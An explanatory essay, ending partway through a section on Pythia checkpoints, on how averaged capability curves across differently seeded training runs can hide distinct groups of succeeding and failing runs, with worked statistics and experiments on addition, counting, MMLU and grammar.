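# How average capability curves hide distinct groups of training runs

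## Training runs, random seeds and what averaging removes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them over many thousands of small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. Chance affects several parts of this process, so a developer who follows the same recipe twice can end up with two different models. The two are usually about equally good, but sometimes one has a skill the other lacks, or both can do a task but go about it differently. Researchers who repeat a recipe often report the models' average score, which may not describe any of them. This matters in AI safety because developers and regulators use test scores to judge whether a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

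### Runs, checkpoints, seeds and curves

A training run is one complete execution of a recipe, ending in one trained model. The recipe specifies the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the training data, the number of steps, and settings such as how far a single step may move the weights. At each step, the algorithm computes the network's error on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so they can later test the model as it was at that point.

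Computers generate random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the starting number that determines the whole sequence. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The ten runs at each size are a sample from the much larger population of models that the same recipe could produce if repeated many times.

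A capability curve plots a test score against training time, amount of data or model size. A curve over training time can come from a single run, since each checkpoint supplies a point. A curve over model size needs at least one separate run per point, and the older set of models that van der Wal and colleagues extended had only one per size. With one run per size, researchers can't tell whether a jump in the score comes from scale or from a lucky seed.

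### Where the randomness comes from

Initial weights and data order are the obvious random choices. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also study random alterations of the training examples (such as flipping a picture left to right), operations such as dropout that randomly disable parts of the network during training, and small irregularities in the software that does the arithmetic. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The results were almost the same whichever source they varied. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and any two runs gave different answers on nearly 11% of the test images.

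One explanation for why training runs diverge is that training amplifies even tiny differences. The researchers who proposed this trained two copies of a model, changing one weight in one copy by the smallest amount the computer can represent and keeping everything else identical. After three passes through the data, one copy had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were at about 90%.

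*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested how long this sensitivity lasts by copying a network partway through training, disturbing one of the copies and then training both on identical batches. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to separate solutions, meaning that a blend of their final weights did worse than either. Later, the same change had no such effect. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline. When they removed the randomness from the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as before. The two findings can both be right, because Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of scores under continuing noise rather than the effect of a single disturbance.

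Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, a phase in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model picks its words partly at random, so each run learns from different attempts. Training can reinforce a good method only in runs that happen to try it, so scores can vary between runs. In practice the spread is often small. *WinDOM* (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning of a model that locates items on a computer screen, using three seeds from the same checkpoint, and the scores stayed within one percentage point of each other on all three tests. *SD-Search* (2026) compares three methods over five seeds each, and the two that use reinforcement learning varied slightly more than the one that learns from worked examples.

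*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a larger spread between runs that differed only in their seed, which set the order of the data and some initial weights. On a test of 1,000 questions, the random choice of questions gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large.

Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many additions in parallel, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism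 in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order of execution can alter the result. The differences are tiny, but training amplifies them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs with everything else held constant diverged within 100 steps on a GPU but were identical on an ordinary processor.

Developers can force a fixed order of operations, though this slows training somewhat, and *DASH* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly standard in industry. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 has an end-to-end deterministic training system. Even then, the guarantee may hold only on one type of machine, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing determinism from reproducibility. Being able to repeat a run exactly also does not reduce the variation among runs, because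 a new seed still produces a different model.

### Ten runs and their average

In a hypothetical example, ten training runs use the same recipe with different random seeds, and each is tested on a skill that a network either has or lacks. The run with seed 1 scores 0% until step 1,000, when it jumps to 100% and stays there. The run with seed 2 makes the same jump at step 2,000, the run with seed 3 at step 3,000, and so on up to seed 10 at step 10,000.

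Three kinds of average are common. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle scores when the number of runs is even. The mode is the most common score.

| Step | Runs at 0% | Runs at 100% | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 7 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
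| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% and 100% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mean score, plotted every thousand steps, rises in a straight line by ten percentage points per thousand steps. No individual run follows that line. Each run jumps from 0% to 100% at a single step and is flat before and after it. At step 5,000 the scores are bimodal, meaning that they form two peaks with few cases (here, none) between them. The mean and the median both fall in the gap.

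The ramp isn't wrong as arithmetic. At any step *s*,

mean score = 100% × (number of runs that have jumped by step *s*) / 10,

so its height is exactly the share of runs that have the skill. The mistake is to read it as the course of learning in a typical run. Ten runs that each improved steadily, by ten points per thousand steps, would produce the same ramp, and the practical consequences would be quite different. A developer who trains a single model and stops at step 5,000 gets, from the steady recipe, a model that succeeds half the time. From the jumping recipe the developer gets a model that always succeeds or one that never does, with even odds.

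The median is a little better here because it has roughly the shape of a real run, staying at 0% until step 5,000 and reaching 100% at step 6,000. But it shows the jump at a single point in training, while the jumps in the individual runs are spread over 9,000 steps.

### The same problem in psychology

*Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces this problem in psychology to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that only the study of individual animals gives valid information about their behaviour. The standard reference is William Estes's 1956 paper on inference from group curves. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot show what form the individual curves take.

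Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, puts the mathematical reason in one line. If *f* is the function that turns a learner's characteristics into a curve, then in general

mean of *f*(*i*), *f*(*j*), … ≠ *f*(mean of *i*, *j*, …).

The ten runs jump at step 5,500 on average. The curve of a run with that jump time jumps sharply there, but the average of the ten curves rises gradually. Smith and Ell simulated a noisier version with 50 learners, who each switched suddenly from guessing to near-perfect answers, at different points in a session of 100 blocks, and the group curve also climbed gradually.

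Simulations show only that this could happen. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reanalysed data from real animals, including pigeons pecking at a lit key that signalled food, rabbits blinking in response to a warning signal, and rats and mice in mazes. They plotted a running total of each animal's responses, which forms a straight line when the animal responds at a steady rate and bends when the rate changes. Their algorithm found the trial where the line bent and tested whether the change was statistically significant. Most animals changed abruptly but at different times, so averaging over them produced a gradual group curve. Gallistel and his colleagues took this as evidence against the textbook view that learning is a slow build-up of associations, and for the idea that an animal starts to respond once its evidence crosses a threshold.

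Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, accepted the point about averages but disputed the conclusion about animals. He gave rats 360 trials over 18 days in which a sound or light came before a food pellet, and counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray. The group average followed a smooth curve almost perfectly. He then fitted a separate curve to each of 22 rats, using a function that could produce either a gentle slope or a near-vertical step. Responding typically rose fairly gradually after a delay. Rats took 24 trials on average to reach 10% of their final rate of responding, and another 129 to get from 10% to 90%. That second figure ranged from 7 trials, which is abrupt by most standards, to 357, nearly the whole experiment.

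Harris also found that searching for the sharpest change in noisy but gradual data can produce a false jump, which could mislead researchers who align curves by their onset. His own fits accounted for only about 30% of the trial-to-trial variation in an average rat, so the exact shape of each rise is uncertain. In support of gradual learning, he cites Kehoe and colleagues (2008), who saw the eyelid responses of individual rabbits grow continuously.

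I read the exchange as unresolved about how animals learn, and close to settled about averages.

Neither side argues that the group curve describes an individual. Individuals of the same species can differ as much on the same task as Harris's fastest and slowest rats did.

Averaging over time has a similar effect within a single learner. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that one score for a whole day's session blurs a change that took a few dozen trials. Widely spaced checkpoints also obscure how quickly a model changes during training. If a model scores 0% at step 10,000 and 100% at step 20,000, the rise may have taken ten steps or ten thousand.

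### When a run learns, and whether it does

The ten runs above differ only in when they learn. If they all train to step 10,000, the differences disappear, much as the two near-identical image classifiers were ten points apart early on and level at the end. If instead three runs jump and the other seven never would, however long they trained, the mean levels off at 30% and only a new seed or a new recipe would help.

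At a fixed stopping point, a run that is slow to learn can look the same as one that never will. At step 6,000, six of the original ten runs score 100% and four score 0%. A recipe that fails four times in ten might produce the same scores. Telling the two cases apart requires longer training or some sign of progress in the runs that still score zero.

Failures can also differ in kind. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports on robot arm controllers trained several times from the same recorded demonstrations. For one controller, SmolVLA, the success rate depended on the seed, and the trained models differed in whether the arm started to move. An average success rate does not distinguish that failure from clumsy handling. For another controller, π0.5, the tests detected no difference between the trained models, so averaging their results loses little information.

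Runs with equal scores may still have learned different things. In the fifty language-model runs studied by van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy was consistent across seeds at each model size, with two exceptions among the largest models. But on two of the question sets, agreement between seeds on individual answers settled at only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is identical answers. This doesn't necessarily mean the runs learned different strategies, since small models often guess and their guesses will often differ. To tell, a researcher needs questions that the different strategies would answer differently.

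## How the average of two groups of runs behaves

With some training recipes, only some runs learn a skill, however long they train. Statisticians call the scores from such a recipe a mixture, which is a distribution made up of two or more groups, each with its own share of the runs and its own spread of scores. The average score can fall even while the successful runs improve.

In a hypothetical recipe, each run either succeeds, scoring around 80%, or fails, scoring around 5%. The success probability, *p*, is the share of successes among all the runs the recipe could produce.

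### The mean and the spread

If *p* is 0.4, about 40 runs in every 100 score 80% and the other 60 score 5%. Their average is (40 × 80 + 60 × 5) / 100 = 35%. In general,

mean = *p* × success mean + (1 − *p*) × failure mean.

With these numbers the mean is 5 + 75*p*, so it rises in a straight line, by 0.75 points for each extra percentage point of success probability. The most common result stays at 5% until more than half the runs succeed, and then jumps to 80%. If *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean goes from 35% to 50%, but the most common result goes from 5% to 80%.

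The taller peak switches from the failures to the successes at exactly *p* = one half only if the two groups are equally spread out. If the successes were spread twice as widely as the failures, the failures would form the taller peak until *p* reached about two-thirds.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, *Between-Group and Within-Group Inequality, and Comparison of Distributions* (2022), give the rule for populations made of groups: the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the group means. With two groups, the second part is easy to work out. Call the difference between the success mean and the failure mean the gap. The success mean lies (1 − *p*) × gap above the overall mean, and the failure mean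 lies *p* × gap below it. Squaring both distances and weighting each by its group's share gives

*p*(1 − *p*)² × gap² + (1 − *p*)*p*² × gap² = *p*(1 − *p*) × gap².

The whole variance is therefore

*p* × variance among successes + (1 − *p*) × variance among failures + *p*(1 − *p*) × gap².

If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the spread within groups contributes 9 to the variance. At *p* = 0.4, the 75-point gap between the group means contributes 0.24 × 75² = 1,350, which is more than 99% of the total.

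| Success probability | Mean | Most common result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 20% | 5% | 30 points |
| 0.4 | 35% | 5% | 37 points |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 5% and 80% | 38 points |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 37 points |
| 0.8 | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 3 points |

Almost no run scores between 20% and 65%, and the scores within each group are close together. A reader who saw only the mean of 35% and the standard deviation of 37 points could wrongly conclude that the recipe is very noisy and that a typical run scores somewhere between 0% and 70%.

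The share of variance that lies between groups is often far smaller. In the American survey data that the Carnegie Mellon notes analyse, average household incomes differ by tens of thousands of dollars between racial categories, yet the categories account for only about 1% of the variance in income. According to the notes, it is also a mistake to say that groups "explain" variance, since dividing a population explains nothing. This matters more when a researcher sorts training runs by their scores, because cutting a single bell curve at its mean also produces two "groups", and the difference between them accounts for 64% of the variance. A large between-group share is therefore weak evidence that two groups exist, and researchers use formal tests to check whether they do.

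### Two ways to gain four points

Suppose a developer changes the recipe and the mean rises from 35% to 39%. The success probability may have risen from 0.4 to about 0.453, since 5 + 75 × 0.453 ≈ 39. Or it may have stayed at 0.4 while the score of successful runs rose from 80% to 90%, since 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5 = 39.

In the first case the best models are no better than before, and the developer is slightly more likely to get one. In the second case the odds are the same but four runs in ten are now more capable than any run of the old recipe. If the test measured a dangerous skill and 85% were the level of concern, the second change would matter a great deal and the first hardly at all. (A third possibility is that the failures improved, from 5% to about 12%.)

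Either change is also hard to detect from the average. The standard error, which is the typical error due to chance in which runs are sampled, shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A researcher would need around 700 runs of each recipe in the first case, and nearly 800 in the second, for a four-point difference in means to be twice its standard error.

Separating the groups makes the second change, the ten-point difference between the successful runs, easy to see. Ten runs of each recipe would give about four successes each, and the difference would be nearly five times its standard error. Separating the groups doesn't make the first change easier to detect, because telling a success probability of 0.4 from one of 0.453 still takes close to 700 runs of each recipe.

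### What one run per size reveals

Developers who study the effect of model size can rarely afford hundreds of runs at each size. Suppose *p* is 0.4 at one size and 0.6 at the next, and a researcher trains one model at each. Four outcomes are possible:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | up 75 points |
| Fails | Fails | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | none |
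| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | none |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | down 75 points |

The true change in the mean is 15 points, but no researcher in this position sees it. More than a third see a large jump, about half see no change, and one in six sees the skill disappear.

This bears on a dispute about emergent capabilities. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues described these in 2022 as abilities that are absent from smaller models and appear suddenly past some threshold of size or computation. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from all-or-nothing scoring, because smoother measures of performance follow a predictable curve.

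Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed a third explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They argue that the odds of learning the skill change gradually with size, and that the jump appears when a researcher happens to get a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next. They later retitled the paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. This explanation and the other two could each be correct for different tasks.

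### The addition and counting experiments

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues needed many runs at every size, so they trained small models on simple tasks. Each addition run took up to six hours on one graphics processor, and each counting run took up to two. The models were transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that gather information from other positions in the sequence. Zhao and colleagues separately varied depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of heads per layer, with head size fixed).

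Both tasks test length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than any in training. In the counting task, the model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it must write the digits of the sum starting with the units, and every digit carries a label marking its place. For 34 plus 28, the tens digits are labelled a0 and the units digits a1, so the correct output is a1 2, a0 6.

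| | Addition | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per size | 200 | 250 |
| Lengths in training | 1 to 35 | up to 30 |
| Test length | 40 | 60 |
| Score that counts as success | above 20% | above 50% |
| Widths tested | 1 to 12 heads, at 6 layers | 1 to 16 heads, at 4 layers |
| Depths tested | 1 to 12 layers, at 8 heads | 1 to 8 layers, at 8 heads |

Earlier work had shown that luck matters on such tasks. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that some runs learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but results differed widely between seeds. They also trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders, and attribute the differences to both. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), five runs of a related addition experiment used identical data and still differed considerably,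 so the initial weights alone were responsible. A few runs can reveal such variation, but it takes many more to see how the results are distributed.

The researchers did 200 addition runs at each model size. At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a low group and a high group, and as the models grew, most runs came to fall in the high group. The most common score jumped at a particular size, both when the researchers added width and when they added depth. The mean, the share of runs above the 20% cut-off, and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually, except for one sudden step between two and three layers.

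The addition experiment shows the same pattern as the hypothetical recipe, where only *p* changed. In the experiment, the successful runs also improved with size, so the mean rose for both reasons.

Test noise cannot account for the two groups, because each addition model was tested on 64,000 sums and the margin of error is well under one percentage point. The choice of cut-off can matter more, since a run that scores 30% counts as a success with a cut-off of 20% but as a failure with one of 50%. But when few runs fall between the groups, as in the hypothetical recipe, any cut-off in the gap sorts nearly all runs the same way. Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups when they used a smoother measure than exact answers, and they found them in language models as well as in these small models.

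Timing is harder to rule out. All the models trained until they had mastered sums or counts at the lengths in their training data, but some of the failures may only have been slow to learn longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, accuracy on lengths beyond the main task's training range rose and fell markedly within a single run. If runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiment behaved the same way, some of them might have changed groups had training stopped a little earlier. There would still be two groups at each moment, but *p* would partly depend on when training stopped.

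### Measuring how abrupt a curve is

Zhao and colleagues borrowed two measures from an earlier study of language-model tests by Srivastava and colleagues. Both take a list of scores at increasing model sizes and divide the total rise by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

linearity = total rise / root mean square of the steps,

breakthroughness = total rise / root median square of the steps.

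The total rise is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared step, so one very large step inflates it. The root median square uses the middle squared step instead, so such a step has little effect on it. A curve nearly flat apart from a single jump therefore gets a high breakthroughness.

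Two invented curves over six sizes show how the measures can differ. The first rises through 5%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Every step is 15 points and the total rise is 75, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 5. The second goes through 5%, 6%, 7%, 80%, 81% and 82%. Its total rise is 77 points and its median step is 1 point, so its breakthroughness is 77. Its linearity is only 2.4, because the 73-point jump dominates the average.

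On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues computed breakthroughness and linearity for each seed across models of every size. Seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness, and its models showed the sudden improvement typical of an emergent capability. Seed 205 had the highest linearity, and its models improved steadily with size. Both sets of models had the same training data and settings. A researcher with only one of these curves could have argued that counting emerges suddenly or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

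A larger network uses the same random numbers to fill a different set of weights. Zhao and colleagues note that the initial weights from one seed have no meaningful relation across sizes. Keeping the seed fixed is standard practice in published scaling curves, but it amounts to drawing a fresh run at each size, so abruptness is not a property of seed 93 itself. A curve jumps where two neighbouring runs come from different groups, and it looks smooth where they come from the same group and that group shifts only a little.

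The two seeds are also the extremes out of 250, so they show the range of curves that luck can produce but not how often a researcher with one run per size would see each kind.

Zhao and colleagues say that published curves tend to jump where the most common score does, because a single run is likely to score near the most common result in its population. This holds when one group is much larger than the other, but barely holds when the groups are nearly equal. At *p* = 0.6, a single run misses the most common result four times in ten, so the size at which a published curve jumps depends partly on chance.

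### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

A gradual change in *p* does not show how the second group first appears. The failing runs might improve together as models grow and only later split into two groups. Or a few runs might succeed outright at some size while the rest still fail completely.

To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the whole distribution of scores at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. This distance reflects how far the scores in one distribution must move to match the other. For two equal-sized sets of runs, it is the square root of the average squared difference in score when the runs are paired in order, from lowest to highest.

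Suppose that at the largest size, nine runs in ten score 80% and one scores 5%. At a size where all ten score 5%, nine of the ten pairs differ by 75 points, so the distance is 75 × √0.9, or about 71. At a size where two runs score 80%, seven pairs differ and the distance is about 63. The distance falls to about 41 when six runs score 80%, and to about 24 when eight do.

On the addition task, the distance to the largest size's score distribution fell sharply when depth reached three layers or width reached two heads. Highly successful runs first appeared at those sizes, alongside many that still failed. If the failed runs had slowly improved together, the distance would have shrunk gradually. Zhao and colleagues propose that the sharp drop marks the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, and the distribution was changing slowly during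 that apparent breakthrough.

The sharp early fall probably reflects a large change in the runs themselves rather than the formula, because the square root reduces the effect of early successes on the distance. In the invented example, going from no successes to two in ten reduces the distance by about 8, while going from six to eight in ten reduces it by about 17.

A researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high, because runs at the smallest sizes that can learn the task usually fail. Suppose *p* is zero up to two layers, then 0.2 at three layers, 0.4 at four and 0.6 at six. A single run at three layers would fail 80% of the time. Single runs at three and four layers would both fail 48% of the time, and the skill would then seem to need at least six layers.

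Minimum capacity can only be estimated, because the tested sizes are some distance apart and even 200 failures out of 200 are compatible with a success probability of up to about 1.5%. The counting task provides stronger evidence of a real limit. Single-layer models all failed on the longer sequences, whatever their width, although they were almost perfect on lengths seen in training. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since 250 runs failed at each of several widths.

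*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why networks larger than the minimum may have better odds. Each attention head searches separately for the pattern a task requires, so more heads mean more chances to find it. If the searches were fully independent, doubling the heads of a recipe with *p* = 0.4 would raise its success probability to 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. In the paper's experiments on two artificial tasks, adding heads reduced the models' error, but this supports the idea only indirectly because the paper reports error averaged over a few runs. Adding layers made the models worse on one task and better on the other.

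An early workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), also titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, separated the effects of depth, which changes the odds of success, and width, which improves the successful models. The later counting results don't fit this separation, because width changed the odds in them too.

### When the average falls as models grow

In the four-layer counting experiment, the mean score and the share of runs above the 50% cut-off both fell and then rose as width increased. But the average score among the runs above the cut-off rose with every increase in width. Over part of the range, then, wider networks were less likely to learn to count to greater lengths, but those that did learn were better at it.

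The mean can fall even when successful runs improve. Suppose that under the hypothetical recipe, a fraction *p* = 0.6 of runs succeed, with successful runs scoring 80% and failed runs 5%, for a mean of 50%. If a wider network raises the score of successful runs to 90% but lowers *p* to 0.4, the mean is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 5 = 39%, a drop of 11 points. With successful runs at 90%, the mean is below the original 50% whenever *p* is below about 0.53.

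The average of the successful runs can rise even when no run improves, because runs that fall below the cut-off are no longer included. For example, six successful runs scoring 60%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 100% average 80%. If the two weakest fall to 40%, below the cut-off, the remaining four average 87.5%. Some of the rise that Zhao and colleagues report could come from this kind of selection. The effect is small when few runs lie near the cut-off. It could be larger for counting than for addition, because the failing runs in the counting task were less tightly bunched on the smoother measures.

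The experiments also don't establish why extra width reduced the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest competition between different solutions to the same task, some of which work only on familiar lengths. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that transformers trained to sort lists learn one of two methods, only one of which works on longer lists. With very small initial weights, about half the runs learned each method. With very large ones, nearly all learned the method that fails on longer lists. Between these extremes, the proportion rose and fell unpredictably. So changing the training recipe without changing the model's capacity can shift *p* substantially, and not always in the same direction. It is unknown whether width affects counting in the same way.

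Large language models also show U-shaped curves. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, re-examined eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Their largest model had 540 billion weights and was trained with five times as much computation as the largest in the original evaluations. On six of the tasks, performance fell as models grew to a certain size, then recovered in larger ones. They attribute this to a distractor in the questions, an easier task that medium-sized models do instead of the intended one and that only the largest models can avoid. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of the same tasks, describes U-shaped curves as consistent with two of the patterns it identified.

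*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) groups the questions in a test by difficulty and finds different trends in each group. Below the model size at which the ability emerges, accuracy on the easiest questions rises and then falls as models grow. Accuracy on the hardest questions drops early and stays near zero, below what guessing would give. An average over questions can therefore hide opposite trends, just as an average over runs can.

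These explanations are compatible with each other. A distractor might capture every medium-sized model, or it might capture only some runs at each size and so lower the success probability. Distinguishing these possibilities requires several runs with different seeds at the bottom of the U, rather than one model per size. All of those runs would do badly if the distractor captures every medium-sized model, but some would do well if it captures only some runs.

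## Evidence that language models learn some skills in only part of their runs

The addition and counting models were small networks, each trained on one artificial task. Their results may not carry over to language models, which learn many skills at once from ordinary text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, one on multiple-choice questions and one on English grammar.

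### Relearning to answer multiple-choice questions

MMLU is a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. To do well, a model must know the subject and reply in the required format. Earlier studies attribute the sudden jumps in MMLU scores to the format.

Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two already trained models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. In each copy, they randomized the weights of the last attention layer and of the output head, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next word. They then trained the whole network further on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions, and repeated the process with 80 different sets of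 random weights.

| Model | MMLU share of the training mix | MMLU accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights | Above 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | All runs around 25% or higher |

A score near 0% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The runs in the low group had not learned to give a valid answer, whatever they knew about the subject. Runs in the high group answered in the right format, and those that scored clearly above 25% had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. If the two groups were equal in size and scored 0% and 26%, the mean would be 13%, which would suggest a model that answers every question but does worse than chance.

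The difference in the last row of the table may come partly from extra training rather than model size, because the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. The larger model's runs also split into groups, at lower shares of MMLU questions, in supplementary experiments with 20 runs per mix.

### Two rules for forming a question

In the grammar experiment, small language models were trained from scratch on artificial English sentences to turn statements into questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" A model could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct for English). Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data.

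For a sentence like "The dog that can't swim will bark", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" and the linear rule gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues tested the models only on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that applies neither consistently scores in between.

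The models also practised copying statements unchanged. The researchers varied the share of these statements that had a clause in the middle, which encourages a model to track sentence structure. When that share reached 10%, the mean score jumped from near 0% to around 80%, but the individual scores formed two groups, one at 0% and one between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some of the 80 runs learned the linear one.

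With that share fixed at 90%, the researchers compared networks of different depths. Three-layer models formed a single group at around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Added depth made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, the two depths would have had about the same mean, and the average would have hidden the effect of depth.

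### Whether pass-or-fail scoring creates the groups

Schaeffer and colleagues object to claims of emergence on the grounds that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. The same objection applies to groups of runs. A model that gets each digit of a sum right 90% of the time will get a 40-digit answer entirely right only about 1.5% of the time, while a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time will succeed 96% of the time. A gap of about ten points per digit becomes a gap of nearly 95 points per sum, so runs that differ by degrees could cluster at the two ends of the scale.

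To check, Zhao and colleagues rescored their models using loss, which has no pass mark. The loss on a token (a word, part of a word or a digit) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. For addition, they took the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged over all the sums:

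error = average over sums of (largest token loss in the answer).

They used the largest loss on any digit because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong but barely affects the average loss. If a model gives 99% probability to 39 correct digits and 1% to the fortieth, its average loss is only 0.12, while its largest loss is 4.6. They supplied the correct earlier digits at every position, so one mistake could not cause others. For MMLU and question formation, they used the negative log likelihood of the correct answer, which is the same kind of loss without picking out the largest.

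The groups also appeared when runs were compared by loss. In the addition task, they were clearest at the model sizes where accuracy had also split the runs most strongly. Even the more scattered failures in the counting task formed a visible bump. For MMLU at the 10% mix, a statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a population with a single peak would produce such uneven results less than once in a thousand tries. The test was also significant for question formation. In the MMLU runs at the 5% mix, loss revealed groups that accuracy had hidden, since runs that all score near 0% can still differ in how much probability they give to the right answer.

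The pass mark did not create the groups on these tasks, though it might on others. The number of peaks can depend on the scale, because a logarithm stretches some parts of a range and squeezes others, and the addition measure is designed to emphasize a model's weakest digit. Stretching a scale can more easily produce a second peak than a wide gap with almost no runs in it.

The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 runs, by contrast, had a single, smooth and nearly symmetric peak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the groups are specific to particular skills and are not a side effect of some runs training badly overall.

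Both results can hold because training loss is an average over every token, and few tokens depend on any one skill. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a multiple-choice question, and that a run without the skill has a loss 3 points higher on those tokens. Its training loss is then only 0.003 higher, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. Runs also differ slightly in how well they learn many other things, and the sum of many small independent differences tends to have a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak.

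### When skills appear in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They studied the fifty Pythia runs described earlier, ten at each of five sizes, and used the saved checkpoints to check whether and when a skill appeared.

The researchers tested each skill with a single prompt. In the repetition task, the model reads a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without its last item, and should continue with 9. A run has the skill if 9 is its most likely next token at the end of training. To find when the skill appeared, they used binary search to locate the first checkpoint that gives the right answer, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This works only if a run never loses the skill after gaining it, and they checked that this held. They dated the skill to the midpoint between the first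 successful checkpoint and the one before it. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the date is accurate to within 500 steps.

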